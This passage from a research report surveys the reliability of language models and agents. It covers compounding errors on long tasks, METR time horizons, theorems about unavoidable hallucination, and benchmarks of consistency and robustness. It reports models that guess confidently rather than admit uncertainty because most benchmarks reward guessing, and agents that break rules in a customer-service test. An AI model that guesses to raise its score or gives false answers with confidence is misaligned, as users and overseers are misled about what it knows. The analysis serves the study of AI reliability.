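Prompting the models to write a chain of thought did not solve this problem, but Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement training did not have it. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement training may have taught the models to aim for the right result instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that old errors may have had less effect because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns and the models rarely looked back at their old answers. Deleting the history helped models without this training too, so developers can reduce the problem without retraining a model.

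They then gave the models many words at once and found the largest number each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result came only three months after Apple's study. If the risk of error is the same at every step, the result implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. But adding numbers is easier than most long tasks, since a model can add them in any order and combine the subtotals.

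A more recent experiment shows that the length of a task can affect even its first steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

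Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. So a developer who measured the success rate on a short task and raised it to a higher power would overestimate these models' success rate on a longer task.

### Time horizons

Such tests count steps, but most jobs have no agreed number of steps. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

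1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a falling curve to each agent's success rate, with human time on a logarithmic scale.
4. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at 59 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. After revising the tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, down from an earlier estimate of 109 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

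These 27 hours measure how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. That is more than three working days, and the model still fails half the tasks of that length.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours.

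The horizons also come from tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's update included some open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Work inside companies may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any three-day job.

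### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

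$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these are 8.7 hours and 23 minutes. To raise the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to 27 hours would take about six doublings, or 22 months at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

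The formula fitted METR's first results roughly as well as METR's own curve. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be a third of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which was within the margin of error. The formula fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant risk of failure would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the human results may mix people of different ability.

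In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In one form it is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the risk is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than Ord's first formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. The table below applies three curves to a model with a horizon of 27 hours. The last column uses the type of curve METR fits, with an 80% horizon about one quarter as long as the 50% horizon, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

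| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well. Their horizons agree within a factor of about two at 80% reliability but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%, so Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Testers could determine the 99% horizons only by measuring reliability on short tasks directly. Showing 99% reliability at one task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, according to the formula for failure-free trials, but METR's original set had 170 tasks across all lengths.

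It is also unclear whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk is constant within every task. At a length of 1 hour, the agent succeeds 73% of the time overall. If all tasks were equally hard, it would then succeed 8% of the time at 8 hours. It actually succeeds 36% of the time, because almost all the successes at 8 hours come from the easy tasks. Someone who saw only the combined results would wrongly conclude that the risk falls during a task.

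Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's first data release, these runs pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In the second release, the result depended on which tasks Zhao included, and it disappeared when he used only tasks for which METR had timed people.

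Even the clearer result assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiment with the 24 calculations shows that this can be false. He recommends that testers record at fixed points during a task whether an agent is still on track, which would show directly when it goes wrong.

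## Whether mathematics sets a floor under the error rate

Checking each step can make errors rare even on very long tasks, but several papers claim to prove that no improvement can eliminate them. The proofs are mostly sound but establish less than the papers' titles suggest, because each applies only to a particular situation: a model that never declines to answer, a truth someone defines to contradict the model, an answer the model gives without working it out, or a request that leaves out necessary information.

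### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its answers in three attempts were July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why training by prediction leads to confident false statements.

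A birthday is an arbitrary fact, one that no rule connects to anything else the model has learned. A model can calculate 48 × 93 without having seen the answer, but it can only guess a birthday that its training text did not contain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how often such guesses must occur. They considered a base model, a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. They assumed, in the model's favor, that the training text contains no false statements and is a random sample of the text the model learns to imitate.

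The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The next birthday statement someone writes is in almost the same position as the one we removed, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

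A base model that imitates the text well will also make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so it will pick the wrong date 364 times out of 365, and about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, here 20%.

The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which here means that if it gives a group of statements a total probability of 20%, those statements make up about 20% of ordinary text. Pretraining tends to produce this match, because a model that gave a group too little probability could lower its loss by giving it more.

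Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and sometimes say "I don't know". If $s$ is the singleton rate, $m$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the miscalibration, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound under the same assumptions.

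The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time. Any program that imitates the distribution of such statements would make the same errors. Removing the randomness wouldn't supply a birthday missing from the training data either.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 statements about movies and varied how many facts appeared only once. The share of false statements rose from almost none when no fact appeared only once to about 50% when every fact did. The bound allows a rate this low because miscalibration also rose.

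They then repeated some training examples to make models overconfident about those facts. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. So the floor depends partly on how developers train the model.

The bound also covers only some kinds of error. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in its training text. They expect most published articles to be mentioned that often, because authors, libraries and search indexes all list them. The same is probably true of well-known court decisions, so the theorem does not show that invented legal citations are unavoidable.

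### Declining to answer

A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never says anything false. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It doesn't violate their theorem, because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense of the word. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a program that says this whenever it doesn't know one imitates ordinary text poorly.

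Post-training can move a chatbot in the same direction. A chatbot that often abstains can still be well calibrated, in the usual sense, on the questions it answers.

A model that lacks 20% of the birthdays people ask about can replace most of its false answers with "I don't know", but abstaining does not give it the correct dates. Abstaining is still valuable where errors are dangerous, since a nurse who reads "I don't know" will check the patient's record. To abstain on the right questions, the model needs some way to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a network's internal numbers contain information about this.

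Developers have had little incentive to train models to abstain, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets three right, and scores 73, although it has made 27 false statements. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

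They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises the expected score only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so guessing with less than the stated confidence lowers it. With $t = 0.75$, each wrong answer loses three points. The model that abstained would still score 70, while the one that guessed would score 73 − 81, or −8.

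Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026):

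| Model | Wrong answers per 100 questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 |

These error rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers half the rest wrongly makes 10 false statements. One that gets only 40 right and answers 11% of the rest wrongly makes about seven. The first model is more useful to someone who can check its answers, but the second may be safer for someone who can't.

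The developers of these models probably trained them on much of the same public text, so differences in singleton rates are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold range. Most of the range must come from how the developers trained the models to behave when they are unsure.

### A question for every program to fail

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim a more general result that does not require the model to be calibrated. They treat a language model as a program that eventually gives one output for every input, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each input. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the correct one for at least one input.

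The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century. Write the models in a list and the possible questions in another, then record every model's answer to every question. With three models and three questions, the result might be:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
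| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers in the last row are the reverse of the answers on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The same procedure works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. The list can include every stage of each model's training, so more training doesn't help. If the questions allow more than two answers, one can also choose each correct answer to differ from those of all the models so far, and every model then makes infinitely many errors.

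The argument is valid, but the "correct" answers in the table are defined only as answers that contradict the models. Xu and colleagues have shown that no program can learn every possible rule from examples, because for any method of guessing, some rule will make it wrong. For example, the intended rule for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 might give 10, but another rule gives 37.

This is as true of a spreadsheet or a chess program as of a language model. It is also true of deterministic programs, the only kind the proof considers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". The same reasoning would rule out error-free software of any kind if it had to learn arbitrary rules from examples.

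The theorem also gives no error rate. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will get a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. With enough good training data, they show, a suitable method can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, even though it still gets infinitely many questions wrong. Their method simply memorizes the answers to short questions. Given enough data, it will have seen nearly all the short questions that people ask, and people rarely ask extremely long ones.

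Nobody could build this in practice, because 26 letters and a space make about 200 trillion possible strings of just ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the method could need a huge amount of data, and they show that no other method would need much less without further assumptions about language. They wanted to show only that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors of real models, and they succeed. If a model makes too many errors, the cause must be its training data or its design.

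The theorem does not support the stronger practical conclusion that Xu and colleagues draw, though it may be good advice, that nobody should let a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as databases, programmed safeguards and human control. Every program, including the software that controls an aircraft, fails at some artificial task, and engineers judge aircraft software by how well it controls the aircraft. Xu and colleagues also concede that their theorem about individual models does not apply to one that can consult outside sources, as many current products do. It also doesn't apply to a model that never answers. But once a model answers a question that was not in its training data, someone can define the correct answer so that the model's answer is wrong.

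### A fixed amount of work

Some questions are hard because they require a lot of calculation. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models must fail at such questions because a forward pass always does the same amount of work for inputs of the same length. One small Llama model performs exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the user asks it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

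"Hallucination Stations" estimates that a pass over $N$ tokens takes about $N^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors inside the network. It then applies a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved with more computing time but not with less. The paper concludes that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a problem of size $n$ that needs at least $n^3$ steps.

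The problem is part of the prompt, so $n$ is smaller than $N$. By the paper's formula, $n^3$ can then exceed $N^2 d$ only if $n$ is larger than $d$, which is usually in the thousands in a large model. The theorem therefore does not rule out correct answers to smaller problems of this kind.

The larger gap is between one forward pass and a whole answer, because a model runs a new pass for every token it writes. The Llama model's figure comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would add at least 64 trillion operations, almost 600 times as many as the original pass.

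Sikka and Sikka also sometimes confuse a problem with one slow way of solving it. One of their examples is listing every string of a certain length that can be made from a set of tokens. With two tokens and a length of 50, there are more than a quadrillion strings, too many to list. They say that a model also cannot work out how many strings there are, but that only requires calculating $2^{50}$, which takes a few multiplications.

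A single pass through the model can do a great many calculations in parallel but only a limited number one after another, because it goes through a fixed number of layers.

The obvious way to find the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is to carry out the rearrangements one by one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a mathematical version of this puzzle. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of limited precision can solve the puzzle in a single pass for lists of every length. With a chain of thought, the transformer can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so each step requires only the latest order and the next rearrangement.

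### What chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate writing is needed for different kinds of problem. If the input has $n$ tokens, their results are:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow, highly parallel calculation can solve |
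| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Also every problem like the five cups, where a machine with a fixed number of states reads the input once |
| Proportional to a power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row includes many problems that need $n^3$ steps or more, which Sikka and Sikka's theorem would put out of reach.

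The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records what the machine did. To find the current symbol at a position on the tape, it uses attention to look up the token that recorded the last change there. It can therefore carry out $t$ steps of the machine by writing $t$ tokens. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine.

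These results show what some transformer could compute, but they don't show that training will produce that transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized form of attention and arithmetic whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may take far too much computation to be practical.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) translated a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program, into 2,027 rules and wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly at temperature zero. Each rule specifies which one or two symbols to write for a given pair of symbols. The machine runs only by applying these rules, so the model could in principle run any program.

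Schuurmans and colleagues could test all 2,027 cases, which is enough if the model is truly deterministic. Their setup needs a small change to the usual way of generating text. The model sees only a short part of a long string, and the software adds each output to the far end, so the string serves as the computer's memory. This computer would be extremely slow, but it shows that a language model can get past the limits of a single forward pass by writing.

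Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models don't escape their theorem. They argue that each pass still has the same limit, and a single step may be too hard. That is true of a badly chosen step, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction divides any calculation into steps small enough for one pass. Sikka and Sikka's better objection is that developers limit the number of reasoning tokens, and many tasks would need far more. A model that has to write out every step will run out of tokens on a large enough problem.

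A token limit doesn't force a model to give a false answer, because the model can report that it hasn't finished. It can also write a short program or call a solver, which can run billions of steps without using tokens for them.

### The traveling salesman

Sikka and Sikka extend their argument to agents that check other agents' work. Their example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Suppose one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. To verify this by comparing the route with every alternative, a second agent would have to examine

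$$\frac{(20-1)!}{2} \approx 6 \times 10^{16}$$

routes. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need almost two years.

This figure applies only if the agent may not use any shortcuts, as Sikka and Sikka stipulate. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method that still guarantees the shortest route. It builds routes one city at a time. If two partial routes cover the same cities and end in the same place, the method discards the longer one, because it can't be part of the shortest route. For 20 cities this takes roughly $20^2 \times 2^{20}$ steps, or about 420 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. David Applegate and colleagues used more advanced methods to find a route through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest.

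A language model couldn't write out 420 million steps in a chain of thought, so the objection about token limits is correct here. But the model could write a program of a few dozen lines to carry out those steps, and a second agent could run its own program to check the route. Many real cases are also easier. A delivery company may only need to know whether a route visits every address and is shorter than 300 kilometers, and calculating the length takes 20 additions.

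No known method quickly solves every instance of the traveling salesman problem, and no computer can solve certain other problems in a reasonable time. In those cases a second agent may be unable to confirm the first one's answer, but an ordinary program would have the same difficulty. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one model alone. For real systems, their argument is a good reason not to trust a model's immediate answer to a large calculation, but it does not show that agents in general cannot check one another.

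### Requests that leave something out

Even a model with unlimited knowledge and computing power can't reliably answer a question that has several possible answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to measure this limit. He calls the input $X$ and the desired output $Y$, and defines the "reliability ceiling" of a task as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

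$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the output before anyone sees the input. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $I(X;Y)$ is the difference between the two. The ceiling is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that the input removes.

Suppose a hospital has 1,024 patients in separate rooms, and exactly two patients share each surname. A visitor gives a surname and asks for the room. Before the visitor speaks, all 1,024 rooms are equally likely, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. The surname narrows them to two, which leaves one bit. It removes 9 of the 10 bits, so the ceiling is 9/10.

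The proof relies on a basic theorem of information theory, that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The model works out its answer from the visitor's question, so the answer can't contain more information about the right room than the question does. This is true of any model, however large, and of any program, whether deterministic or random.

The name "reliability ceiling" is misleading, because $R^*$ is not a success rate. In the hospital example, $R^*$ is 90%, but the best possible guess is right only half the time. $R^*$ can also be much lower than the success rate. Suppose 99% of the people who contact a clinic can safely stay at home, and nothing in their messages distinguishes them from the 1% who need urgent care. The ceiling is then zero, but a program that tells everyone to stay at home is right 99% of the time. Neither number is enough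 to judge whether that program is safe, because it gives the wrong advice to every patient who needs urgent care.

Majumdar divides the gap below a perfect score into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable gap, $\delta_r$, comes from information that exists but is missing from the input. In the hospital it is the patient's first name. The subjective gap, $\delta_u$, comes from differences of taste or judgment that no further information would settle. This gives three classes of task:

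| Class | Gaps | Examples | What can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Arithmetic, formal proofs, fully specified code | There is no gap to close |
| Ideally verifiable | Resolvable only | Factual questions, code with an unclear specification, medical diagnosis | Retrieving documents, asking the user, further medical tests |
| Unverifiable | Subjective, perhaps with a resolvable part | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Only the resolvable part can be closed |

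He proves that adding relevant information can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. If the hospital's chatbot asks for the patient's first name, and no two patients share a full name, the ceiling rises from 0.9 to 1. Retrieval from a database that lists only patients and rooms would not help, because the chatbot still wouldn't know which of the two patients the visitor meant. Developers therefore need to find out what information is missing before choosing a remedy.

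Existing models may not reach a ceiling of 1. If a question fully identifies a person, only one birthday is correct, so by the formula the input leaves no uncertainty. A base model that never saw the date will still get it wrong, for the reason Kalai and Vempala gave. A model can also make a mistake in a long sum, even though arithmetic is fully verifiable.

The subjective gap includes differences that are not errors. A couple who ask for a wedding poem may be happy with any of a thousand, so it is not an error to produce a different poem from the one another writer would have written. Majumdar makes this allowance for computer code by counting two programs that pass the same tests as the same output. For writing, a gap remains even with this allowance, because readers disagree about which poems are good and no single poem will please them all.

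As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on published tests. The leading models have similar scores on most writing tests, well below the maximum, but on the mathematics tests where their scores are similar, they are nearly perfect. This pattern fits his theory, but the models could also have similar scores because they share weaknesses, or because the people and programs that grade writing are inconsistent.

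Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly and that no method yet exists for estimating it from limited data. A company can still apply the distinction informally by asking whether two experts with all the relevant records would agree on the answer. If they would, the company can look for the records the model lacks. If they wouldn't, Majumdar recommends leaving the subjective part of the task to a person.

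## Whether reliability improves as models become more capable

More capable models make fewer mistakes on most tests. Researchers disagree about whether reliability on tasks the models can already do improves along with their ability or much more slowly. If reliability rises with ability, anyone who wants to trust an agent with refunds or patient records may only need to wait for a better model. Otherwise, developers have to work on reliability separately.

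### Easy questions, asked many times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models get easy questions right every time. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original question. They also required that at least one model from a small panel fail each prompt at least once in four tries. The prompts were therefore chosen partly because models had failed them, so the test's error rates don't apply to everyday requests.

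Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each prompt six times, without tools. The main score estimates the chance that a model would get four attempts at each of a family's four prompts right, which is 16 correct answers out of 16. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt $j$ are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This scoring is very strict. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores 1 on three prompts and 5/15 on the fourth, so a single mistake lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3. A second mistake on the same prompt lowers it to 1/15, and a third to zero.

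The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged only 85.8%. The table compares some of the scores with two calculations based on independent errors:

| Model | Single attempts | Family score (all 16) | If every attempt had the same independent risk | If only the four prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
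| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 8% |

The fourth column raises the single-attempt rate to the 16th power. The real scores are much higher because a model tends to fail on the same prompts each time. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times, so trying again almost never changed the result.

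The last column is the chance of solving one prompt four times in a row, raised to the fourth power. These values are close to the real scores, so failing one prompt is a poor predictor of failing the other three. For each of the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, whereas a model that lacked the skill a family tests would tend to fail all four.

Solving a family at least once in 16 attempts is too generous a test of ability. A model that always solves three of the prompts and never solves the fourth would pass, yet its family score would be zero. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability because the models passed this test on nearly every family. But they also estimate that about half of the average shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half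 from prompts with mixed results.

Models from different companies also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts produced 11 failures in total. A second opinion from another company's model would help little on a prompt like that.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

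An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to errors in reading a picture, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. A second judge put the share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include a picture. In 40% of the cases that the judge examined, the answer was close, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text than with pictures. These are the family scores for Gemini 4 Carbon:

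| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Extra reasoning raised the score for counting objects by an average of only 1.9 points across the 18 models. This is probably because a model can use a chain of thought to correct a mistake in sorting a list, but if it has misread a picture, it reasons from the wrong facts. Not every model benefited. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

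### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about agents in a study that they first released in February 2026 and later revised, correcting a mistake in how they calculated consistency. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
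| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, is a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

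Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied from run to run. On GAIA, they were no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the online version of the study, reaches the same conclusions and adds that reliability depends heavily on the type of task, so an agent that does well on open-ended research may do badly at customer service. The newest models in the paper are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The top models in *Humanity's First Exam* are all newer.

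Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and therefore varies more between runs.

Their consistency formula may also explain part of it, since it gives full marks for always failing a task but none for solving it half the time. Suppose a small model always solves 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 80. A large model always solves the same 20 and solves each of the others half the time. The large model is at least as good at every task:

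| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20% | 60% |
| Solved five times out of five | 20% | 22.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.2 |

As a model learns a task, its consistency by this measure first falls and then rises. Rabanser and colleagues expected a similar pattern across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, with results varying most on tasks of medium difficulty. Instead, consistency mostly rose or fell steadily from level to level, so the formula is probably not the whole explanation.

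The overall score also includes things a customer might not care about. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and only a ninth of the score depends on whether repeated runs give the same result. An agent that always books the right flight would lose points for searching in a different order each time. The order matters to an auditor but not to most travelers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that varied methods can be useful and suggest that users leave out measures that don't fit their purpose.

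### Sensitivity to rewording

For their rewording test, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate on the paraphrased instructions by its rate on the originals. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

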